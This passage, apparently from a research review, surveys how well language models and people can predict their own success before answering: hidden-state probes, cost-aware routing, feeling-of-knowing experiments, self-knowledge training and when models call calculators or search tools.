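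Ashok and May's result conflicts most directly with that of Zhu and colleagues, who reached an AUROC of about 0.81 to 0.83 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set that both teams used. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues called a question easy only if the model got it right three times, which removes many lucky guesses, and they trained a non-linear network on the hidden states throughout each answer. Neither team tested the other's labels or probe, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

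Ashok and May also found that the model was more likely to answer incorrectly when the probe mispredicted its choice. The model may not have settled on an answer when its choice is hard to predict. If so, a failed prediction is a weak sign that the answer is wrong.

Their probes were less accurate when the model wrote more, but the correlation was only about −0.06. The probes in this comparison predicted the model's choices rather than its success, so the comparison adds little to the results on reasoning budgets.

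### Choosing among models by predicted success

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which model should answer each mathematics problem. They had five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings. Each option had its own probe. For each question *q*, the router chose the option *i* with the highest value of

*p*ᵢ(*q*) − λ*c*ᵢ

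where *p*ᵢ(*q*) is the forecast chance of success, *c*ᵢ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose the forecasts are 0.95 for an option with a cost of 1 and 0.90 for one with a cost of 0.3. With λ at 0, the router chooses the expensive option. With λ at 0.1, the values are 0.85 and 0.87, and it chooses the cheaper one.

The table gives the results on the 5,000 MATH test problems, with costs based on the prices of a commercial provider.

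| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B at the medium setting for every question | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B at the high setting for every question | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router with λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router with λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Router with perfect forecasts | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matched the accuracy of the high setting at about 70% lower cost. An operator could save more by using the medium setting for every question, without any forecasts, and would lose only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Compared with the medium setting, the router gained a modest 0.7 points and cost about 7% more. Most of the advertised saving comes from the high setting being poor value on these problems.

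The router's result with λ at 0 is better evidence that the forecasts are useful. The router sent each question to the option with the highest predicted success, and it was more accurate than any single option while costing a third less than the high setting. It also did better than a router based on question embeddings, which sent 94% of the questions to the high setting and reached 92.0% accuracy for $38.60.

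The gains depend on how much the options differ. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone got 94.5% for $0.43, while the router cost $0.47 for the same accuracy. On AIME 2025, the router matched the high setting's 28 correct answers out of 30 for $1.13 instead of $1.74, though a different set of 30 problems could easily give another result.

Zhu and colleagues used their forecasts to decide how many times to attempt each question. Their system made one attempt at questions it classed as easy and up to ten at the others. On the three datasets they tested, this was more accurate than using five other ways of estimating difficulty, and it used fewer tokens or a similar number. They also found that a forecaster trained on one model doesn't work on another. One trained on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.50 on Llama 3.1 8B, no better than guessing, so each model in a routing system needs its own forecaster.

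Routing of this kind doesn't require predicting whether a question needs recall or reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B uses the same weights at all three reasoning settings, so the difference between the forecasts for the high and low settings estimates the benefit of longer reasoning. That estimate can be poor even if both forecasts are accurate. If both probes mostly detect the same general difficulty, they will rank the questions in much the same order, and comparing them won't help much to identify which answers longer reasoning would correct. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how well each probe predicts success, but not how well the difference between two probes' forecasts identifies the questions that change from wrong to right.

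## First-glance judgements by people and by language models

Before answering a question, people also have to decide whether to recall the answer or work it out. Psychologists call the sense that an answer is in memory a feeling of knowing. In experiments from the 1990s, people made this judgement quickly and fairly accurately, but they based it on how familiar the question looked rather than on the answer. Researchers have since asked language models for similar judgements, and familiar material can mislead the models too.

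### Recall or calculate, in less than a second

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, showed people arithmetic problems with two-digit numbers, such as 23 × 27, and gave them 850 milliseconds to choose between recalling the answer and calculating it. A follow-up by Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, describes the rules: people who chose recall had 1.4 seconds to start answering, those who chose to calculate had 20 seconds, and correct recall in time earned much more than correct calculation. This gave people good reason to choose recall when they thought it would work. They knew none of the answers at first, but many problems were repeated, and they gradually learned those answers.

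These are all reasoning questions, since anyone can work out the product, but after enough repetitions a person can also recall it. When choosing, the person is therefore predicting whether recall will succeed rather than which type of question it is, and the choice determines how they answer.

People usually chose well. One possible explanation is that the answer had already started to come to mind within the 850 milliseconds. Repeating a problem makes both its numbers and its answer more familiar, so Reder and Ritter varied how often people saw a problem's parts independently of how often they saw the whole problem. They also showed some familiar pairs of numbers with a different operation, so people had not learned the answer.

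People were as likely to choose recall for these switched problems as for the originals. Overall, the frequency of a problem's parts predicted their choices better than whether they knew the answer did. Their judgements were usually right because people usually know the answers to problems they have seen often.

#### Ruling out a glimpse of the wrong answer

Schunn and colleagues noticed a gap in this argument. People might have mistaken a switched problem for the original and begun to recall the original's answer. In that case they would still have been responding to an answer, though the wrong one.

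To test this, they gave 25 students and graduates problems that used either multiplication or an invented operation, written #. To work out 52 # 34, a person adds the tens digits, adds the units digits, multiplies the two sums, triples the result and keeps the last two digits. That gives 8 × 6 × 3 = 144, so the answer is 44. Recalling the answer correctly in time earned 50 points, and calculating it correctly earned 5.

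A quarter of the trials used special problems that usually vanished as soon as the person had chosen. People answered these problems only two out of every seven times, so one that appeared 28 times got only 8 answers, about as many as an ordinary problem that appeared 7 times. People should have chosen recall about equally often for these two problems if they relied on a glimpse of some answer, but much more often for the one they had seen 28 times if they relied on the problem's familiarity.

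People tended to choose recall when a problem was familiar, even if they had become familiar with it a day earlier. Schunn and colleagues explain this with a computer model of memory. In the model, seeing the numbers and the operation activates a stored record of the problem, and the person chooses recall if the record is active enough. The person tries to retrieve the answer attached to that record only after making this choice. A switched problem partly matches the original's record, so it can activate that record too.

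#### Other sources of the feeling

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar separation between confidence and recall with pairs of words. When people had already rated the first word of a pair for pleasantness, they felt more confident that they knew the second, but they recalled it no more often. Having people produce the second word themselves, instead of reading it, improved their recall without changing their confidence.

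However, these people had already failed to recall the answers they were judging, so their judgements were not first impressions. In a third experiment, on general knowledge questions, earlier exposure to the answer also strengthened the feeling. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) propose that the two influences act at different times. The familiarity of the question matters first, and whatever information comes to mind matters later, but only if the question seemed familiar enough for the person to keep trying.

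### Signals in the brain within 200 milliseconds

Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task with electrodes on people's scalps. The main trials used 16 problems, each shown 5, 10 or 20 times. The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed the choices of 19, excluding people who never recalled a correct answer in time or whose recordings had technical problems.

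They measured the accuracy of the choices with d′, a standard measure of how well a judgement separates two kinds of case:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A hit was choosing recall and then answering correctly in time, and a false alarm was choosing recall and then failing to do so. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination, and a hit rate of 84% with a false alarm rate of 16% gives a d′ of about 2. The average d′ was 2.17, close to the 2.04 in Reder and Ritter's study.

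The researchers then compared trials on problems that people had seen between 11 and 20 times. Activity over the front of the head was more positive when people went on to recall the answer correctly than when they chose to calculate. This difference appeared about 200 milliseconds after the problem did, and a second difference followed between 300 and 550 milliseconds. Paynter and colleagues suggest that the first signal reflects how easily the brain processes a familiar sight, and the second a stored record of the problem becoming active.

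The signals may only measure familiarity, because both also grew as people saw a problem more often. The comparison covered problems shown 11 to 20 times, and the correct recalls may have come mostly from the upper end of that range. It also included only about seven correct recalls per person. The experiment shows that information related to the choice is available early, but it's weaker evidence that the brain already registers whether the answer is known.

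### Asking a model before it may write any working

Researchers can forbid a model to write out a solution before it judges a problem, instead of setting an 850-millisecond deadline. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for a gut-feeling score from 0 to 1, a topic label and a short reason. The prompt banned calculations, steps and partial answers. Each model then solved the problem and gave a second score for its confidence in the answer.

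The test used 100 problems involving text, code and images. The table shows how well each score separated correct from incorrect answers for seven of the models, measured by AUROC.

| Model | Score before answering | Score after answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 |
| Trinity | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 |
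| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 |

Most of the first impressions were informative, and five of the seven models gave better forecasts after answering than before. But 100 problems are too few to rank the models reliably. Trinity solved only 4% of them, so its AUROC depends on about four correct answers.

The scores were often poor estimates of accuracy. When the researchers grouped Gemini 3 Flash's problems by its first score, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.47 on average.

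A first impression can mislead on a reasoning question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a score of 0.30 to an easy programming task, printing one of three words depending on which of two hands was raised. It then wrote a correct program on its first attempt and rated its confidence at 0.99. Cao and colleagues explain that the first score reflected whether the model knew this particular problem, not whether it could solve problems of that kind. In Reder and Ritter's task, a low feeling of knowing would have been harmless, because it would have led the person to calculate. If a system treats the same score as a forecast of failure, it may look for help that the model doesn't need.

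#### What the scores add to a retry system

Cao and colleagues used both scores to decide when Sonnet 4.6 should try a problem again, up to a limit of four attempts. After each attempt, a small classifier fitted to the 100 test problems took the two scores as input and either accepted the answer or triggered another attempt. If there were several attempts, a separate call to the model chose one of the answers without being given the scores.

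On 1,859 other questions, this system raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% and the average cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. It used its extra attempts more efficiently than a method that made four attempts at every question and then chose among them, which reached 53.7% and cost $1.42 per question.

Whether the first-glance score contributed to this is much less clear. In a separate test on 100 questions, the full system got 47% right, compared with 45% without the first-glance score and 42% without the second score. A single attempt got 44%, and repeating questions at random, with the same average number of attempts, got 45.7%. The confidence interval for the full system ran from 37% to 57%, so this test can't establish that either score helped. The system also attempted every question at least once, whatever the first-glance score was.

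### When a model learns new facts

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, draw directly on the psychological work but define the feeling by what the model does, and make no claim that the model has any experience. They ask the model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compare the probabilities it gives to the two possible replies:

*J* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

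If the model gives a probability of 0.3 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", *J* is 0.75. *J* can be computed without a written answer, so it is a success prediction in the strict sense.

The researchers measured this score on trivia questions, then trained each model on more facts and measured it again. Finally, they trained the updated models to make the judgement itself.

| Model | Accuracy before → after learning facts | AUROC before → after learning facts | AUROC after also training the judgement |
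|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 0.735 |

The two smallest models could barely judge their own knowledge before training, while the largest did fairly well. Learning facts made all seven models more accurate but made six of them worse at this judgement. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 12 points of accuracy and lost almost all of its ability to tell which answers would be right. Training the judgement afterwards more than made up for the loss, but not in every model family. Two LLaMA-2 models stayed at an AUROC of 0.500 even after this training.

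Fu and colleagues propose a training method that keeps a model's judgement of whether it can answer a question consistent with its ability to answer it. They first let the model write its own answers and correct only the wrong words, which changes the model less than training on complete new answers. They save several versions of the model along the way, then train a separate set of weight changes to judge whether each version can answer each question. The correct judgement may be "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one, so learning a fixed label for each question isn't enough. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the model for a correct judgement followed by a correct answer or a valid explanation of why it can't answer.

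Qwen2.5-7B's judgement initially had an AUROC of 0.688 on 1,000 TriviaQA questions that the model had not trained on. Ordinary training on facts reduced it to 0.519. Under the new method, it was 0.603 after the first stage, 0.770 after the second and 0.809 after the third. For the last figure, the model writes some brief reasoning before it judges, so the judgement is no longer purely a first glance.

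An existing method called EliCal, which trains a model to express its confidence, scored 0.810 on the original model but only 0.618 after the first stage of the update. The new method's advantage is therefore that it tracks changes in the model's knowledge, and an operator whose model never changes may not need it. Fu and colleagues don't compare any of these scores with a text-only baseline, so some of the success may come from recognising which questions are generally hard.

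### A familiar name and a missing fact

Fu and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the psychologists' experiments on familiarity. They placed short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, excluding any text that contained the correct answer, and measured the trained model's judgement and its accuracy.

| Text before the question | Average *J* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
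| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

Unrelated words sharply lowered the model's confidence, although its accuracy rose slightly. Incorrect sentences about the right subject raised its confidence more than correct ones did, while accuracy fell a little. The surrounding text therefore affects the judgement in ways that don't match the model's ability to answer.

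This is weaker evidence of familiarity than it seems. A false sentence may supply a wrong answer, and the model may then be confident because it has an answer. Schunn and colleagues had to rule out the same explanation for people. Related words are a cleaner test, but they also improved the answers, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Fu and colleagues didn't run the test on the model before its judgement training, so they can't tell whether the training created this sensitivity.

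A wrong answer that comes easily seems to increase confidence. The model got 1,149 questions wrong in all 16 attempts. The average *J* was 0.413 when its wrong answers varied widely, and 0.808 for the 31 questions where it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. Across all 1,149 questions, *J* rose only weakly with the consistency of the wrong answers (rank correlation 0.24), but this fits the idea that information that comes readily to mind strengthens a feeling of knowing.

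#### Recognising the person without knowing the fact

Research on models' internal workings suggests how familiarity could produce a confident error. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a tool that breaks a hidden state into components called features. Some features became active when the text named a film, city, song or athlete that the model could recall facts about, and others when the model didn't recognise the name. Artificially strengthening a "known" feature could make the model invent facts about an unknown name, while strengthening an "unknown" feature could make it decline to answer a question about a well-known one.

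*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features promotes declining to answer and is active by default when a user asks a question. A recognised name activates other features, which suppress the first group. The model therefore says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines when asked about an invented person.

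This mechanism goes wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar name probably suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though it could not recall a paper by Karpathy, so it produced a plausible answer instead. The same may have happened when Mistral 7B gave a wrong birth year for A. A. Milne, an answer that scored high on the correctness direction in experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

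As with the switched arithmetic problems, the judgement fails when a familiar part of the question usually goes with a known answer but in this case does not. A useful test set would therefore pair well-known names with obscure facts about them, because a model could pass a test that compares only famous people with invented ones just by recognising names.

### Training a model to report what it knows

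Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train self-knowledge without rewarding such shortcuts. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate prompt, whether it knew the answer. They calculated d′ from the replies, counting a "yes" as a hit if the model answered the question correctly and as a false alarm if it answered incorrectly.

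Simpler measures than d′ can overstate how well a model judges which questions it will get right. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its results on 90.71% of questions, the highest rate among three commercial models. But it answered 92.68% of the questions correctly, so always saying yes would have matched more often. The published figures imply that it said yes to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. Its d′ was only 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

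The training method creates many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. It scores each copy and moves the original towards the changes that did well:

θ′ = θ + α · (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ εᵢ

Here θ is the model's weights, εᵢ the random changes in copy *i*, *F*ᵢ that copy's score relative to the others, *N* the number of copies and α the step size. A copy earns two points when it answers correctly and says it knows the answer, one point whenever it says it doesn't know, whether its answer is right or wrong, and nothing for a wrong answer it says it knows. Rewarding only the match between the two replies would be risky, because a model could score perfectly by answering everything wrongly and always saying it doesn't know.

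Across five small open models, d′ rose from a range of 0.04 to 0.64 to a range of 0.89 to 1.02. Qwen2.5 3B's rate of "yes" replies rose from about 23% to 71% on questions it answered correctly, and from 15% to 31% on those it got wrong. The improvement also appeared with a single prompt that let the model reply "I don't know", a format never used in training. With that prompt, the 3B model's decision to answer or decline matched its ability on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

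#### Does the training go beyond familiarity?

To rule out familiarity, Park and colleagues used invented events, which could not have appeared in Qwen2.5 1.5B's earlier training. They trained the model on half of a set of questions and answers about these events, then used ordinary trivia to train it to judge what it knows. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and they conclude that the model was using its new knowledge.

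The experiment rules out familiarity from the original training, but not from the new lessons. The model had seen half the questions together with their answers, and its accuracy was about 51%. If it mostly answered the questions it had seen and failed on the rest, it could judge well just by recognising them. Schunn and colleagues dealt with this by showing people some problems without letting them answer. The equivalent here would be to train the model on some questions without their answers.

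The result also depends on very few "yes" replies. After the training, the model's yes-or-no reply matched whether it answered correctly on 48.97% of the questions about invented events, down from 53.92%. Saying no every time would have matched on 48.91%. Together with a positive d′, these figures imply that the model said yes to fewer than about 3% of the questions. It may have ranked the questions slightly better, but it said no to almost all of them, including nearly all of the half that it answered correctly.

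### How far the comparison with people goes

People and models can both make an informative judgement before answering, and in both, surrounding cues can change the judgement without improving the answer. The comparison is weaker for how they reach that judgement. People make it before recall. Fu and colleagues looked for the corresponding stage in Qwen models by corrupting the subject of a question, then restoring the hidden states one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the model did most to recover the yes-or-no judgement. Earlier research on other models had found that recall of facts depends mainly on layers about a third of the way through.

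A model may therefore have begun to recall the answer before it forms the judgement. Reder and Ritter rejected an early glimpse of the answer as the explanation for people's judgements, but it remains plausible for models. Any model has to prepare its next word in its later layers, whatever that word is based on, so the evidence from the late layers does not prove this explanation.

The people in Paynter's study had also practised the 16 problems earlier in the same session, so their d′ of 2.17 in judging them doesn't show that people know themselves better than a model with a d′ of 1 on thousands of trivia questions.

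The model studies also left out the choice between recalling an answer and calculating it, which was central to the original experiments. They covered only predictions of whether a model would answer correctly. Researchers could train a model on the answers to some multiplication problems, show it others equally often without answers, and then ask it to choose between answering immediately and working the problem out in writing. If it chose an immediate answer equally often for both groups, it would be relying on familiarity, as people did. If it did so only for the problems whose answers it had learned, its judgement would be closer to checking its own memory.

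## Knowing when a calculator or a search is needed

A language model with a calculator or a search engine can either answer a question directly or write a tool call, a short command that another program runs before returning the result. Models often choose badly, calling tools for questions they can already answer and sometimes skipping a tool when they are likely to be wrong. Yet a linear probe on a model's hidden states can often predict, before the model writes anything, which questions it will get wrong without a tool. Researchers disagree about whether this means models know when they need one.

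### Three kinds of task

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduces When2Tool, a test with 18 environments in three categories. Each environment is a family of tasks with its own simulated tools.

| What the model has to judge | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Can I compute this? | 20 + 20 | 39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703 − 702,386,298 |
| Do I know this? | The year humans first landed on the Moon | The year of the Accord of Velmorath, an invented treaty |
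| Can I execute this reliably? | The output of a program that prints the length of "hello" | The number of steps to get from 27 to 1 by halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1 |

The computation and execution tasks are reasoning questions, since each task contains everything the model needs. Most of the knowledge tasks are recall questions, but some can be worked out, such as decoding a message with every letter shifted 11 places along the alphabet. The published answer to one of these is CIPHER, but the message, NWTPYE, decodes to CLIENT. If the test itself contains such errors, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong and seem to need a tool. Such errors are probably rare, since several models scored above 90% with tools.

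To find out which tasks needed a tool, the researchers had six Qwen3 and Llama models answer without one. A task counted as needing a tool for a model if that model failed it. On average, the models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. But the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only 37.0% of the easy tasks, so it needed a tool for most of them.

This label records whether the model fails without a tool, which is nearly the same as whether a tool would help, because the tools here return exact answers.

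The researchers trained a probe on the hidden states at the last prompt token for 900 tasks. On another 2,250 tasks, it predicted the need for a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model. The AUROC was still at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so the probe did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

These figures combine all three categories. A test on ordinary factual questions suggests that it is harder to predict when a model needs knowledge. For Qwen3-4B, a probe trained on 250 questions reached 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on Natural Questions, while one trained on 225 When2Tool tasks reached 0.93 on When2Tool. The invented names in When2Tool's hard knowledge tasks may explain part of the difference, because an unfamiliar name is easy to detect.

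### Using the probe to control tool calls

Without special instructions, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls on the 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of such tasks without tools. Telling models to use tools only if necessary changed little. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls by 0.46 per task on average but also lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

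The researchers also asked the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy then fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the tool call but never wrote a valid one. This was a failure to follow the required format, so it is weak evidence about whether the model could judge its own ability.

Their remedy, Probe&Prefill, supplies the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe's estimate of the need for a tool is below a cutoff, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite of what that sentence says. With the cutoff at 0.5, the method reduced tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points. The reduction was selective, at 0.66 calls per easy task but only 0.24 per hard task.

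Individual models differed widely from the average. Qwen3-4B made 38% fewer calls and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points. For that model, the simple instruction to use tools sparingly worked better, cutting calls by 23% and raising accuracy by about two points.

Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points, but the probe probably contributed little to this gain. The model's accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% at every cutoff the researchers tried, even though a low cutoff gives most tasks the sentence about needing a tool and a high cutoff gives most tasks the other sentence. Having any opening sentence seems to have helped.

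The clearest evidence for the probe comes from Qwen3-4B. The researchers kept the opening sentences but replaced the probe with the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether it could solve the task alone. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the model's judgement. However, the probe had been trained on 900 labelled tasks, while the model judged itself without any such examples.

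The reduction in real searches is harder to attribute to the probe. On 250 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different articles, Probe&Prefill cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404 and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. But telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut searches to 367 and left accuracy unchanged, so most of the reduction did not require a probe. On Natural Questions, Probe&Prefill cut searches by only 6% and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

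### Recognising a need without acting on it

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* compares computation and knowledge directly, using 4,000 arithmetic expressions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which test whether models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers asked each model every question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model answered wrong at least once. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it.

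This definition is strict because a model that is right 95% of the time on a question has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all ten answers right. The label for such a question therefore depends heavily on luck, and no probe could predict it perfectly. Increasing the number of attempts from 5 to 15 raised the average share of arithmetic questions labeled as needing a tool from 26.2% to 34.7%.

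The table shows how often each model's choice disagreed with these labels. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the disagreement for a model that never called a tool.

| Model and questions | Skipped a needed tool | Called an unneeded tool | Total | If it never called a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
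| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

In seven of the eight cases, never calling a tool would have matched the labels better than the model's own choices did. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often for expressions it could reliably solve (31%) than for those it couldn't (25%). But the totals count both errors equally, although an unnecessary calculation usually does little harm and skipping a necessary one can produce a wrong answer.

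#### Where the gap arises

The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They scored both with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. In Llama-3.1-70B, the need probe scored at least 0.4 at 86% of the tested layers and token positions for arithmetic, but at only 40% for TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest that an arithmetic expression shows how difficult it is, while the wording of a factual question gives little indication of its difficulty. The probe for tool calls reached 0.4 at 90% or more of positions on both sets.

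The directions used by the two probes were partly aligned in the middle layers of some models. In the last layers at the final token, where the model produces its next word, they were almost perpendicular. In the last layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, their cosine similarity was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA. The researchers conclude that the models often detect the need for a tool but fail to call one.

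The right angle supports this argument less than it seems to, because it may just reflect the models' behaviour. Whether the models called a tool was only weakly related to whether they needed one, and probes trained on two weakly related labels should find directions almost at right angles.

Changing the hidden states provides stronger evidence. Pushing them along the action direction corrected at least 94% of the wrong choices on arithmetic and between 66% and 99% on TruthfulQA, so that direction affects tool calls. The researchers did not try the need direction, because no output directly shows a model's estimate of its need. They could still have checked whether pushing along it changed the model's tool calls. If it didn't, that would be good evidence that tool calls don't depend on the need direction.

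They also forced the models to follow the need probe on questions the probe had not been trained on. For Qwen3-8B, disagreement with the labels fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 37.8% to 14.8% and from 28.7% to 15.9%, in the same order. Following the probe beat never calling a tool by about 26 points for Llama on arithmetic, but by only five or six points for Qwen on either set. These results measure agreement with the labels and don't show how many final answers improved.

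### Tool calls for problems a model can already solve

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, reach a different diagnosis. They estimated each model's ability much more precisely, by sampling 1,024 answers per problem without tools. They then let the model run Python code and counted how often it did. They describe what they measured as "internal knowledge", but the problems came from GSM8K and the AIME competitions, so the study tested reasoning, not factual recall.

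The models did not consistently make fewer tool calls as their ability rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even where more than 90% of its unaided answers were correct. Where fewer than 20% were correct, it and Gemini 3 often made none. The amount of overuse is uncertain, because another evaluation by the same researchers recorded only 0.56 calls per problem for Qwen3-8B on the easier part of GSM8K.

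Some of these calls made answers worse. For six models accessed through commercial interfaces, average accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems fell from 93.2% without tools to 86.4% with them. On the harder problems, it rose from 16.4% to 46.0%. Both changes are somewhat exaggerated because the researchers used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools, so luck put some problems in the wrong group. In the analysis with 1,024 samples, which largely avoids this error, tools still reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on problems it could solve more than about 80% of the time.

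Whether a tool call is worthwhile also depends on the resources it uses, as does the choice among models by predicted success. Zeng and colleagues point out that if training rewards only the final answer, even a tiny improvement in accuracy justifies a call, however many resources it uses.

Their training experiments support this explanation. During reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. When they subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct answer, the model's average across three test sets dropped from 5.1 calls to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 51.9% to 50.8%. Rewards can't be the only cause, because calls that lower accuracy are a mistake even when they carry no penalty.

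### Errors in both directions

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required tools, some required none, and others combined the two, such as naming the capital of France and giving today's weather there. Each model stated which of the available tools it needed in one run and did the task in a separate run.

They compared the set of tools the model chose, *X*, with the set the task required, *T*:

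overuse = |*X* \ *T*| / |*X* ∪ *T*|

underuse = |*T* \ *X*| / |*X* ∪ *T*|

The numerator of the first fraction is the number of unnecessary tools, and the numerator of the second is the number of missing ones. Both fractions divide by the number of different tools in the two sets combined. If a task needs only a weather service and the model also calls an encyclopedia, overuse is 1/2 and underuse is 0. If a task needs no tools, choosing any tool gives an overuse of 1.

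| Model | Required tools it left out | Said it needed a tool when none was required | Called a tool when none was required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 5.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 31.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 3.7% | 55.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.8% | 63.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 42.7% | 92.0% | 54.5% |

GPT-5 usually reported correctly that it needed no tool, but often called one anyway. This resembles the gap between recognising a need and acting on it, although the evidence here is the model's statements, not its hidden states. Qwen3-235B reported needing tools far more often than it called them. So a model's statements aren't always a better guide to its needs than its tool calls.

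Asking a model whether it needs a tool can also change whether it uses one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity*, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to this question for all 817 TruthfulQA questions, and then made no tool calls. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate runs.

Another weakness of their labels is that they are the same for every model. The researchers counted a tool as necessary if it did something that language models in general can't do reliably, such as fetch live data, read private records or carry out complex calculations. On the tasks labeled as needing no tools, GPT-5 produced an acceptable answer only 60.8% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did so 96.2% of the time and called tools far more often. Of the 18 models, the seven with the lowest success rates on these tasks called tools on 41–68% of them, and the other eleven on 55–86%. Differences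 between the models could explain this pattern, but the pattern still makes it hard to treat every call as waste.

### Does the model know, or does the probe?

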